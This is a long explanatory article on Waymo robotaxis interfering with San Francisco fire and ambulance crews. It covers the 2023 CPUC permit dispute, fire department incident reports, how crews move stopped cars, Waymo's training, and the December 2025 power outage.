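# Waymo and San Francisco's first responders: emergency-scene interference, the fire department's complaints and the company's response

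## The 2023 dispute over driverless cars in San Francisco

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. In San Francisco, one of its first cities, the cars came into conflict with firefighters, police, ambulance crews and 911 dispatchers. In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department (SFFD), which also runs ambulances, recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars blocked its crews or drove into emergency scenes. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, used those records to argue against the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The state let both companies expand. Cruise has since left the business, while Waymo has grown. In 2026 city officials and the federal vehicle safety regulator were complaining again.

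In the first half of 2023, neither Waymo nor Cruise had a full robotaxi business in the city. Waymo could charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco if a safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and could give free rides without one. Cruise could also charge for rides with nobody at the wheel, but only in parts of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to an announcement by the state's passenger-transport regulator, CPUC (2023). Both fleets were small. That August, Waymo said it had 250 active cars, with about 100 on San Francisco's streets at any one time, and Cruise had permission for 303, Mission Local reported.

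A Waymo car that cannot determine how to proceed can request help from a remote agent, a company employee who can advise the car or talk to people near it. Remote agents do not steer. They suggest a path, which the car evaluates before driving itself, according to August 2023 testimony by David Margines, a product director at Waymo (CPUC, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023). If remote help fails, Waymo sends staff to fetch the car. The company can also direct its cars to stay out of a zone around an emergency, called an avoidance area, often after a message from the city.

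### Who could decide what

Two state agencies regulate these cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may operate. It approves each company's "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the cars may drive. Waymo's covered all of San Francisco at any hour. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether robotaxi companies may carry passengers for money. A company needs a DMV permit before it can get one from the CPUC, and if the DMV suspends its permit, the CPUC permit lapses automatically.

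The city had very little power of its own over driverless cars, so its main recourse in 2023 was to petition the CPUC. Waymo and the CPUC both pointed out that local police can enforce traffic law, but San Francisco (2023) objected in comments to the commission that state law gave officers no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reminded the commissioners in *CPUC Status Conference* that a human driver who fails to yield to a fire engine pays $490 and gets a point on their licence. Government Technology reported that a later bill for local control of driverless cars stalled in the legislature, but that its author, Senator Dave Cortese, planned to bring it back.

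### The protest and the delays

Waymo applied on December 12, 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night. It used an "advice letter", a streamlined written procedure that the CPUC had chosen for such permits in 2020. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which files the city's comments on driverless cars with the state, replied in January together with two other local bodies.

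City officials accepted that Waymo should run a commercial service and did not ask the commission to refuse its request, but they wanted the service to grow in steps. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) includes a page of praise for the company. Under the officials' proposal, Waymo would stay out of the downtown core and off the streets at peak hours until it had carried a significant volume of passengers for several months without seriously disrupting traffic or transit. Its fleet would grow in increments such as 100, 200 and 400 cars. The companies would publish data on how often their cars stopped in traffic lanes and for how long, and the public would have at least 30 days to study the data before each expansion.

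The reason for caution was that since late May 2022 people had been calling 911 about driverless cars stopped in the road, sometimes for hours. The officials acknowledged that most of these cars belonged to Cruise, but they could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or had simply driven less, because the CPUC did not collect the data needed to find out.

Waymo responded on January 30 with mostly legal arguments. It said the city was raising policy objections, which the advice-letter procedure does not allow, and reopening questions the commission had settled in 2020. Waymo also argued that the DMV was the agency responsible for vehicle safety and had already approved the area and hours it requested, and that the limits on Cruise's service had no bearing on its own. It said the unplanned stops were new facts and that an advice letter was the wrong place to consider them.

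By the spring, the city could no longer treat the problem as mainly Cruise's. On May 11, CPUC staff published a draft approval with none of the limits the city had requested. In comments on May 31, San Francisco told the commission that monthly reports about Waymo's driverless cars had risen sixfold since January, and attached summaries of 18 SFFD reports involving Waymo or Cruise. The city asked the commission to write new reporting rules before deciding, or to approve only a limited service in the meantime.

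In June Nicholson told the *Los Angeles Times* that the cars were "not ready for prime time". The commission was due to vote late that month but postponed the vote to July and then to August 10. SFist (2023) attributed the delays to the complaints from police and firefighters. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because the commission held a hearing on those complaints before the vote.

### The hearing of August 7

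Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who led the CPUC's rulemaking on driverless cars, called the hearing, and three of the other four commissioners attended. The commission had sent questions in advance, asking how often the cars had stopped unexpectedly, how often they had impeded first responders, and how long it had taken to clear them.

Waymo reported that its cars had traveled more than 3 million miles without a driver across all its cities and had met an active emergency vehicle about once every hundred miles, or some 30,000 times. It said that first responders never noticed the car in the overwhelming majority of these encounters. In San Francisco, between January and June, the company counted 58 times when a car carrying a member of the public stopped somewhere unexpected and someone had to retrieve it. First responders were present at four of these incidents. Retrieval took about ten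 minutes on average, and the rate of these incidents per mile was 80 percent lower in June than earlier in the year. Rob Patrick, who led Waymo's work with first responders, added that the company had reviewed a list of incidents with SFFD leaders and shown them software changes that should make similar ones less likely.

Nicholson said that she was not against the technology and granted that it could bring fewer drunk and speeding drivers. She objected to the two companies' cars interfering with her crews, who had by then filed 55 written reports of it. A fire can double in size in a minute, she said, so a retrieval time that sounds short to a motorist is very long for a fire crew. She also argued that the companies had only recently begun to listen to her department and that full authorization would leave them with "no reason" to continue.

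These two sets of numbers count different things, so they do not contradict each other. Julia Friedlander, the SFMTA's senior manager for automated driving policy, told the commission that the city had just reviewed a handful of troubling incidents with the companies. The companies had recorded none of them as a retrieval or a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a car that has stopped safely because it cannot continue its trip. Waymo's count of 58 would therefore leave out a car that blocks a fire engine for three minutes and then drives off on a remote agent's advice. The ten-minute average is also unclear. San Francisco (2023) noted in a later motion that Waymo did not explain whether it measured the time from when the car stopped or from when someone decided to send a person.

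The two sides also disagreed about what would count as improvement. Friedlander said the companies would be ready for broad expansion when the number of SFFD reports was falling, and it had just risen from 50 to 55 in a week. Waymo measured events per mile. As a fleet grows, the rate per mile can fall while the number of blocked engines rises, so both sides could be right. The rate is the better test of whether the software is improving, but the total matters more to a fire chief planning emergency coverage, and an unlimited fleet threatened to raise it.

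Cruise and the city disagreed about whether the vote would enlarge the fleets. Cruise told the commissioners that they were deciding only about fares, because the DMV had already granted permission to operate at full scale. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took the same position in *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) and questioned how fares alone could cause an expansion. The city replied that a company that can charge for rides has a reason to put more cars on the road. This seems hard to deny, although Waymo said that it would grow "in a very measured way".

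### The vote and Resolution TL-19144

On August 10, after six and a half hours of public comment, the commission approved both companies' applications. Mission Local (2023) reported that each vote was 3-1, with Shiroma dissenting and Commissioner Karen Douglas absent. It also noted that Commissioner John Reynolds, a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, did not recuse himself.

*Resolution TL-19144* (2023) explains the CPUC's reasoning on Waymo, which was based on the 2020 decision that created the permit. Under that decision, an applicant needed the DMV's permit, the CPUC's ordinary charter-carrier permit, a statement that it had operated for 30 days in the approved area, a way of telling passengers that the car had no driver, and a Passenger Safety Plan describing how it would protect them. Waymo had supplied each item, and staff found the plan reasonable. The 2020 decision set no performance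 threshold and did not require services to expand in a particular order. The commission therefore held that it had no basis for imposing either requirement on Waymo, and it left the hours, area and fleet size to the company. It ruled that the city's protest was improper, for the reasons Waymo had given, and treated it as a comment.

The commissioners agreed that unplanned stops and "improper interactions with first responders" were hazards to passengers and the public. But they called the city's reports "anecdotes", judged them too weak as evidence to change the outcome, and invited the city to help design better data collection in a separate rulemaking.

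The commission clearly had the stronger case on injury rates. The city had tried to show that Waymo's cars injured people more often than human drivers do. It counted two injury collisions in about 1.92 million miles, which scales up to 104 per 100 million miles, against a national average of 80. Two collisions are too few to support that comparison, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 13 to 375. The national average also combines city streets with rural highways. According to Waymo, its car touched nothing in one of the two collisions, and a driver rear-ended it in the other.

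The commission's position on interference with fire crews was weaker. It faulted the city for lacking systematic data that only the companies held and that the commission had never required them to report. Its finding that Waymo had a good safety record rested largely on crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which don't cover cars that block a fire engine without hitting anything. San Francisco had called it "backwards" to approve first and write the reporting rules afterwards. It had also argued that the DMV's approval set the most the commission could allow, and that the commission was free to allow less.

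Shiroma dissented because of the missing information. In remarks that San Francisco quoted in its motion, she said the commission could not yet comprehensively evaluate the safety of driverless cars, especially their effect on first responders. No state or federal rule required the companies to report incidents involving first responders, and Cruise and Waymo defined their terms differently. John Reynolds, who voted with the majority, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed they could make roads safer and trusted the companies and first responders to work out problems together.

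### The court case and the end of Cruise

On August 16 the city filed a motion to suspend Waymo's new permit, arguing that a short delay would do the company little harm, and a parallel motion against Cruise. The next night a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, and the passenger went to the hospital. At the DMV's request, Cruise cut its San Francisco fleet by half. On October 2 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the street. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Most of the early complaints were about Cruise, but after its cars were gone, nearly all the later ones were about Waymo.

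The legal challenge continued against Waymo's permit alone. On September 11, San Francisco (2023) had applied for a rehearing on three grounds: the advice-letter procedure was inadequate for such a contested decision, the commission had neglected its statutory duty to protect the public as well as passengers, and it had skipped an environmental review. The CPUC refused both the rehearing and the suspension on November 9, a date given in a neighbouring county's objection to Waymo's next expansion, *County of San Mateo's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19150* (2024). In December the city asked the state Court of Appeal to revoke the permit, according to The Robot Report. Its lawyers told the judges in November 2024 that "there are no guardrails", as reported in *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval* (Atkins, 2024).

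The city lost when the court upheld the permit on January 14, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reported that the three justices also rejected the extrapolated crash rate. California courts defer heavily to the CPUC, and would have overturned this decision only if no reasonable person could have reached it. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a law firm's summary, gives the justices' reasons for upholding it. They found that the DMV knew far more about the safety of the vehicles, so the commission could rely on it and focus on passengers. They also noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision when it was made, that the recorded incidents involving driverless Waymo cars were few and fairly minor, and that isolated traffic violations did not disqualify a carrier. The ruling settled how much freedom the commission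 had, but not how often Waymo's cars get in the way of fire crews. The commission still lacked the data to answer that question when it voted.

The commission has kept using the same procedure. In March 2024 it let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the Peninsula south of San Francisco (California Globe, 2024). Its staff approved a further expansion in Northern and Southern California on August 14, 2026 (CPUC, 2026). In August 2025 the commission opened a new rulemaking on driverless passenger service. A power outage that December stalled Waymo cars across San Francisco. In comments to the CPUC afterwards, the city listed three events in which driverless cars had directly affected the SFFD's response.

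## What the fire department's reports recorded

The reports that Nicholson cited to the commission in August 2023 were internal SFFD "Unusual Occurrence" forms. When a driverless car got in a crew's way, an officer filled one in, usually within a day or two, and sent it up the chain of command. Battalion, division and deputy chiefs could each add a note. Headquarters staff passed some of the forms to the city's driverless-car specialists, who could raise them with the company.

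Cyrus Farivar of *Forbes* obtained the forms through an open-records request, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* in Understanding AI. The released file, the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence*, covers April 2022 to August 21, 2023. Some incidents appear twice, because two officers wrote them up or because a superior sent a form back for correction. The file describes 68 separate incidents, 65 of them in 2023. Of those 65, 43 involved Cruise cars and 21 involved Waymo cars. In the remaining case, a driverless car trapped Engine 36 in its station on May 4, and the officer did not name the company.

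Cruise had a larger share of the reports, but it also had more cars. Cruise said it operated 150 to 300, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, a reprint of a June 2023 *Los Angeles Times* story. Waymo had about 100 on the streets at any one time. In a crude per-car comparison, the two records look similar, so Cruise's larger share does not show that its cars behaved worse.

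The chiefs' notes show that the department changed how it collected reports during 2023. On April 26 a deputy chief wrote that he believed many more incidents were going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure their crews filed reports. In June the department replaced the general form with one titled "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", which had boxes for the company, the licence plate and the time the company took to respond. Only 16 of the 65 incidents in 2023 happened before May. Both companies were driving more by the summer, but part of the increase probably came from the instruction to report.

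### Five kinds of interference

For the August 7 hearing, Nicholson and colleagues sorted the reports into five categories: blocking travel to an emergency, blocking a station, driving into an emergency scene, contact or near-misses with people or equipment, and unpredictable driving nearby. Many incidents fit more than one category.

On the morning of March 21, an officer was driving Battalion 10's command car along Palou Avenue with lights and siren on. A Waymo car coming the other way turned left across the officer's path and stopped there for about a minute. By the time it pulled over, the call had been canceled. The officer knocked on the car's window several times to report the fault but got no answer, and the car drove away.

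In other cases a Waymo car stopped facing a fire vehicle in a narrow street, so the crew had to reverse. When this happened to Truck 11 on Roanoke Street on April 25, the officer asked the remote agent to send the car into an adjacent driveway. The agent replied "yes, I understand", but the car did not move. On June 15 a rescue crew had to back down Julian Avenue, which delayed it by about four minutes on a medical call. On June 24 Engine 1 was stuck facing a Waymo car on Falmouth Street when a call came in for an unconscious person with abnormal breathing, and the engine had to back out and go another way.

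Six of the 21 Waymo incidents took place at fire stations. On May 9, Truck 5 was backing into its station on Webster Street when a Waymo car stopped behind it, then kept creeping forward. A firefighter pounded on the window and reached a remote agent, who could not reverse the car and said the firefighter could not move it either. The window began to close while the firefighter was leaning in. The crew gave up and drove Truck 5 around the block, and the Waymo left before anyone from the company arrived.

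The two incidents at Station 2 were more serious because they held an engine inside. On June 5, a Waymo car blocked the bay as Engine 2 was leaving for a patient who was short of breath. The car's passenger got out and walked away. An officer climbed in and told the remote agent to move the car. The officer described the agent as "flustered", and the agent took more than two minutes to move it. On June 7, another Waymo car blocked the same bay for more than eight minutes, and Engine 2 could not respond to a medical call. The car stayed there until someone put it into manual mode, which lets a person in the driver's seat move it. Mission Local (2023) listed both incidents among the standout reports when it published the forms that August.

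The clearest case of a Waymo entering an active emergency scene came on August 5, at a car fire by the Legion of Honor museum. The Waymo turned into the street and stopped between the fire engine and the burning car, so firefighters had to carry a charged hose around it. Members of Truck 14 then got in, switched the car to manual mode and moved it. The officer recorded that Waymo took 25 minutes to respond. On June 28, at another fire, a firefighter stood in front of a Waymo to keep it off a charged hose and then put a wheel chock under its tire. The car drove over the chock, made a U-turn and left.

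Several of the near-misses happened on March 21, when a windstorm brought down trees across the city. About six hours after the Palou Avenue encounter, Battalion 10's command car came up behind another Waymo on Dolores Street. The Waymo moved right to let it pass, then turned back sharply and accelerated toward the command car's rear. The officer sped up to avoid being hit. That night two Waymo cars drove fast toward a crew that had just cleared a fallen tree on Missouri Street. One stopped a few feet from the engine, and the other swerved around it and stopped a few feet from the officer. On July 2 a Waymo lurched forward and nearly struck a firefighter who was holding back traffic while Truck 3 reversed into its station.

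No officer reported a Waymo car hitting a person, a hose or a fire vehicle. The closest case was on August 16, when a rescue squad collided with an SUV while trying to get past a Waymo that had stopped in front of it. Cruise cars, by contrast, ran over hoses more than once, and a senior officer put the damage from one such incident, also on May 9, at several thousand dollars. A Cruise car also came closest to interfering with a rescue. Early on July 14, it stopped in front of an occupied apartment building with fire coming out of a top-floor window and blocked both places where Truck 5 could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then set up on the far side of the street.

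Unpredictable driving could be dangerous even when it caused little delay. On June 15, a Waymo car stopped on Interstate 280 when a fire engine came up behind it with its lights on, and the crew turned the lights off to get the car moving again. On August 20, another Waymo started and stopped three times as it crossed in front of Truck 12, whose driver had to swerve into the oncoming lane.

### Why the totals differ

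The published totals for 2023 range from 39 to 68, mainly because they cover different periods.

| Source | Published total | Period covered | Incidents in the released forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firehouse, June 2023 | At least 39 | From January 1, 2023 | 38 by June 30 |
| Nicholson and colleagues, August 7 | About 50 | 2023 | 51 |
| Mission Local, August 8 | 55 | Probably from April 2022 | 54 |
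| Understanding AI, after August 21 | At least 68 | From April 2022 | 68 |

The figure of 55 makes sense if it includes the three incidents from 2022 and one from January 22, 2023, when a firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it. Mission Local described the report of the January incident, but the later release does not include it. In *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, a story for NPR, Kerr dated all 55 to the previous six months, which is hard to reconcile with the forms. The forms do contain five incidents from the first week of August, which matches Nicholson's remark in the same story that five had happened in the previous week.

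City officials also cited a much larger number, almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began. The Star's *Robotaxis stressing cities out* (2023) put it at more than 600 between June 2022 and June 2023. This separate, citywide count covers incidents involving driverless cars, not just blocked fire engines.

### Incidents per mile

To gauge the scale of the problem, Lee compared the number of incidents with the distance the cars had driven. Waymo and Cruise had together driven more than 4 million miles in San Francisco since the start of 2023, and he counted about 60 incidents with the SFFD in that time, or fewer than one for every 60,000 miles. He concluded that in the vast majority of their encounters with emergency vehicles, the cars behaved better than they had in these incidents.

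His arithmetic is right, but incidents per encounter would be a better measure than incidents per mile, because a car can only obstruct a fire crew when it meets one. Waymo's cars met one active emergency vehicle every 100 miles across San Francisco and Phoenix, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* (2023). If that rate also held for Cruise, 4 million miles would bring about 40,000 encounters, and 65 incidents would be about one for every 600 encounters. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the forms do not cover every incident and Waymo's encounters include police cars, whose crews would not file reports with the fire department.

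For the fire department, the number of calls matters more. Nicholson estimated that it received 160,000 a year, so the 65 incidents come to roughly one for every 1,600 calls, or two a week. That was a small share of the department's work in 2023, but Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had said that San Francisco could take several thousand of his company's cars, perhaps ten times as many as it then had. With ten times the mileage and no improvement in the software, crews would have faced about three incidents a day.

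Lee's calculation also combines the two companies, so it gives no rate for Waymo alone. It can't be compared with a rate for human drivers, because no similar figures exist for them. Two emergency physicians told Lee that people often get in the way of ambulances too. He guessed that driverless cars were the bigger nuisance, but he could not tell by how much.

One of the earliest forms shows why the comparison is difficult. In April 2022 Engine 12 was driving to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. A Cruise car then stopped beside the truck in the opposite lane, blocking the street. The garbage collector ran back and moved his truck, and the engine got through. Human drivers often block streets, and the officer would probably not have written a report if the Cruise car had not been there. But a human driver can also see the problem and fix it in seconds.

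### What the forms missed

The forms understate the number of incidents. None dates from February 2023, although body-camera footage described by Kerr shows police struggling on February 9 to keep a Waymo car from rolling over a charged hose at a large fire. The file also has nothing on the night of June 9, when, according to Firehouse, a robotaxi blocked a lane in front of crews responding to a mass shooting. The August 17 collision between a Cruise car and a fire truck is missing too, perhaps because the department files crashes under a different rule.

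Some of the incidents were trivial. Officers filed reports about a Waymo whose passenger had fallen asleep and a Cruise car that drove through the spray at a training drill. The Cruise car had a person in the driver's seat, who waved. One officer's superior called a report about a Waymo that blocked Collingwood Street for ten minutes "somewhat confusing".

The forms do not make clear whether anyone was harmed. In at least seven of the 21 Waymo incidents, a crew was delayed on its way to a call. Four of those were medical calls, but the officers did not record what happened to the patients. Nicholson acknowledged in June that robotaxis had not yet killed or injured anyone by getting in the way. The Star also reported that self-driving cars delayed an ambulance by seven minutes, though its patient was not in critical condition.

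Only one report in the file links driverless cars to a death, and the cars were Cruise's. On August 14 a city bus hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets. The ambulance crew wrote that two stalled Cruise cars had blocked the two right-hand lanes, delayed their departure and contributed to a poor outcome. The man died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital. Cruise then showed Lee video in which both cars stood in the same lane while other traffic passed on the right. One car left before the crew had loaded the patient, and the other stayed for about a minute afterward. The emergency physicians Lee consulted thought a minute was unlikely to have mattered with injuries so severe. The department later said its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise.

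The crew was wrong about the lanes but right that a Cruise car was stuck at the scene, where it stayed for more than six minutes. Officers wrote most of these forms from memory after a busy call, and the public can seldom check them against the cars' recordings. The forms are reasonably good evidence that a car got in the way, but weaker evidence of how long it stayed or what difference it made.

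### The data the companies kept back

Waymo and Cruise could have filled many of these gaps, but they did not have to report unplanned stops, and they claimed confidentiality for parts of the quarterly data they did have to file. The city set out these complaints in June 2023 in *Joint Post Workshop Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, written with the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The city proposed that companies report every unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that required help from a person, remotely or on site. Waymo and Cruise objected that such data would be difficult and expensive to collect. The city replied that its transit agency had used a system since 2009 that automatically saves video when a bus brakes hard or turns too sharply, and that 920 vehicles now had it.

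From January to June 2023, fire officers filed reports on 16 Waymo incidents, while Waymo counted only four retrievals with first responders present. The two counts are compatible because Waymo's left out empty cars and cars that drove off without a retrieval. But a regulator who saw only Waymo's figure would have missed most of what the crews were complaining about.

In September 2023, two Bay Area members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, asked NHTSA to collect more data (Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area lawmakers want Cruise and Waymo turn over safety data*, 2023). The dispute continued after Cruise shut down. After the December 2025 power outage, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

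### The counts of 2024 and 2026

In February 2024 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported, from fire department data, that incidents were falling. The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributed most of the drop to Cruise grounding its fleet the previous autumn. Cruise cars had accounted for two-thirds of the incidents in the 2023 forms, so grounding them would have cut the total by about that much even if Waymo's cars had not improved.

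The next figure came in July 2026, when ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) quoted Mariano Elias of the SFFD as saying that the department had "31 internal documents" about driverless cars. He described much the same procedure as in 2023, in which an officer writes a report and a deputy chief collects the reports and meets with the company. Elias did not say what period the 31 documents covered or how many concerned each company. They cannot be everything the department has recorded, since the 2022 and 2023 forms alone describe 68 incidents. If they cover a single year, Waymo's much larger fleet was causing fewer reports than the two companies had in 2023, but if they cover a month or two, reports had become much more frequent.

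Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had seen improvements over the previous couple of years, but that the companies "need to do better". Supervisor Connie Chan was working on a fee the city could charge when a driverless car impedes an emergency response. If the fee passes, the city will need records that show which car was in the way and for how long.

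## How crews get a stopped car moved, and what Waymo teaches them

Fire crews drive around a stopped car if there is room, Mariano Elias of the SFFD told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026. But he said fire engines had also ended up nose to nose with Waymo cars, which detect the siren and stop. If the stopped car is blocking the engine's way, the delay depends largely on how quickly someone can get it to move.

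### From hand signals to a tow truck

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted to the CPUC in February, describes the steps crews usually take to move a stopped car. A firefighter first walks up to the car and tries to direct it with hand signals. This takes one person away from the emergency and works only if the car recognizes the gesture and has somewhere to go.

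If the car doesn't move, the firefighter tries to reach a remote agent through the car's outside speaker and microphone. Waymo cars also carry a QR code that firefighters can scan to report a blockage. Elias said the code works only some of the time.

The other way to reach the company is its 24-hour, toll-free first responder hotline. Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, and for the car's number, licence plate and location (*Emergency response guide and law enforcement interaction protocol*, 2024). In San Francisco a 911 dispatcher often makes the call for the crew, so the crew has to relay these details through the dispatcher.

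Once a crew reaches an agent, the agent tries to reposition the car. Because agents only advise the car, they can understand what a crew wants and still fail to get the car to do it, as happened to Truck 11 on Roanoke Street in 2023. When US senator Ed Markey (2026) questioned seven companies, they refused to say how often their agents intervene, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how close the agents are to being overloaded.

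If the agent can't move the car, Waymo can release it to the crew in manual mode. A firefighter either gets in and presses any disengage button on the steering wheel, which starts a call with Waymo's staff, or phones the hotline. The firefighter then asks for manual mode and may have to prove their identity. Until Waymo agrees, the gear selector, parking brake and start button don't work. This presumably keeps strangers from driving the cars away, but it also keeps a crew from taking over a car without reaching the company first. In 2023 this process worked for Truck 14 at the Legion of Honor fire but not for Truck 5 on Webster Street.

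Opening any door stops the car from driving itself, so if a car is creeping toward a hose, a firefighter can hold it in place without anyone's permission. But the crew must shut every door before an agent can send the car away. If the doors are locked, Waymo can open them remotely, and the guide tells crews to break a window if they need to get in at once.

As a last resort, Waymo sends a field team, which has to get through the same traffic as everyone else. If a crew can't reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide allows the crew to move the car by any appropriate means but warns that this will probably damage the sensors. Waymo recommends using a flatbed truck, which fire crews don't normally have with them. On July 4, 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of battery power, and tow trucks had to clear them from the road.

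Every way of moving the car except hand signals and brute force requires an available Waymo employee. Training can help a crew reach that employee sooner, but it doesn't help if no one answers.

### What the training covers

Rob Patrick, a retired California Highway Patrol commander who spoke for Waymo at the August 2023 hearing, leads the training. His team has more than 120 years of combined experience as first responders. They give local police, fire and ambulance services hands-on sessions with the cars well before Waymo opens to the public in a new city.

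The programme has grown quickly. By August 2023 Waymo had trained 2,500 people, including more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters. By December 2024 it had trained more than 15,000, from over 75 agencies, and a year later more than 25,000. By 2026 Waymo was reporting on its *First Responders* page that it had trained more than 35,000 people in person, at over 150 agencies. These totals cover everywhere Waymo has offered training, so much of the growth probably comes from its expansion to new cities. They do not show how many of San Francisco's current firefighters have taken the course.

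In 2024 TÜV SÜD, a safety-testing and certification company, reviewed the programme. It found Waymo's emergency-response protocols consistent with best-practice guidelines from SAE, the automotive engineers' society. It also took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognize an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene. Waymo said when it announced the result that the programme was the first in the industry to get such a review from a third party.

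The review covered procedures and what the cars could do under test conditions. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for the problems San Francisco was complaining about: how often the cars block crews on real streets, how long callers wait on the hotline and how long a stuck car takes to move. The review's standards were also partly Waymo's own, since the company's head of safety best practices said in the same announcement that Waymo had spent years informing the industry's guidelines.

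On December 18, 2025, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, announced a free online course it had developed with Waymo (GHSA, 2025). The course supplements the hands-on sessions and is open to tow-truck operators as well as police, fire and ambulance crews. Its first module covers where the cars operate and how they respond to emergency vehicles, the second how to approach and interact with a car, and the third how to free passengers and disconnect the battery. Participants who pass a quiz at the end can download a certificate.

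City officials objected in 2023 that Waymo's training did not address the problems their crews were having, and that the remote agents needed training too. The fire department's forms from that year mostly support these objections. Training might have helped a crew that did not know how to request manual mode, but several officers reached an agent and still could not get the car to move. Waymo accepted part of this argument only after a much larger failure, and then gave its hotline staff more training.

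### The power outage of December 20, 2025

Two days after the online course was announced, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post written a few days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. On December 20 its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up.

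Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC a fuller account in a filing on January 30. Its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

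The hotline was also jammed. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. The 911 center was taking about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, so it could hardly spare the people. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo himself. At a hearing of city supervisors in March, Waymo apologized and said that the surge in requests that stranded the cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported.

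Three of these blockages affected the SFFD directly. The first was at the substation, where firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo before other units could get in. This was well before the backlog Waymo described, so the backlog probably does not explain this blockage.

The second involved an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Seventh and Natoma streets. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and asked Waymo to move the car. At 5:55 they called again to ask when a field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

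The third was a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. At 5:32 p.m., dispatchers sent crews and messaged the driverless-car companies to avoid the area. They repeated the message at 5:37. The first engine got through, but a Waymo had stopped across Grant Avenue and blocked another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

### What the outage figures count

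Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of almost two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA reported at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops.

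Waymo concluded that its own total did not indicate its effect on traffic. It said that not all the stops took place at dark traffic lights, and that some were due to congestion, erratic human drivers or ordinary delays such as a crowded merge. It could not be certain that a car had needed help without an expert reviewing each stop. Some of the retrieved cars had also been parked out of the way.

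These points about the total are fair, but better data could settle most of them. A stop of two and a half minutes and a 50-minute street blockage each count as one event, and the 96 percent could include either. Waymo had filed details with the CPUC but claimed they were confidential, so the city could not see how long each stop lasted or whether it was near a fire station.

The city's count was much smaller, at 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked city transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Most reports came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and the busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved the cars themselves, while the city had documented at least four.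 The city warned that its staff had been too busy to record everything, and that it could not easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

Three obstructed responses are not many for a department that received 801 calls in 24 hours, though the number of cars that needed help at once is more worrying. On an ordinary day one agent handles a stuck car, but on December 20 hundreds of cars needed help from the same staff while emergency calls were rising. San Francisco expects the same combination after a major earthquake, when broken gas lines could start fires and people might have to evacuate along the blocked streets.

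### Waymo's fixes

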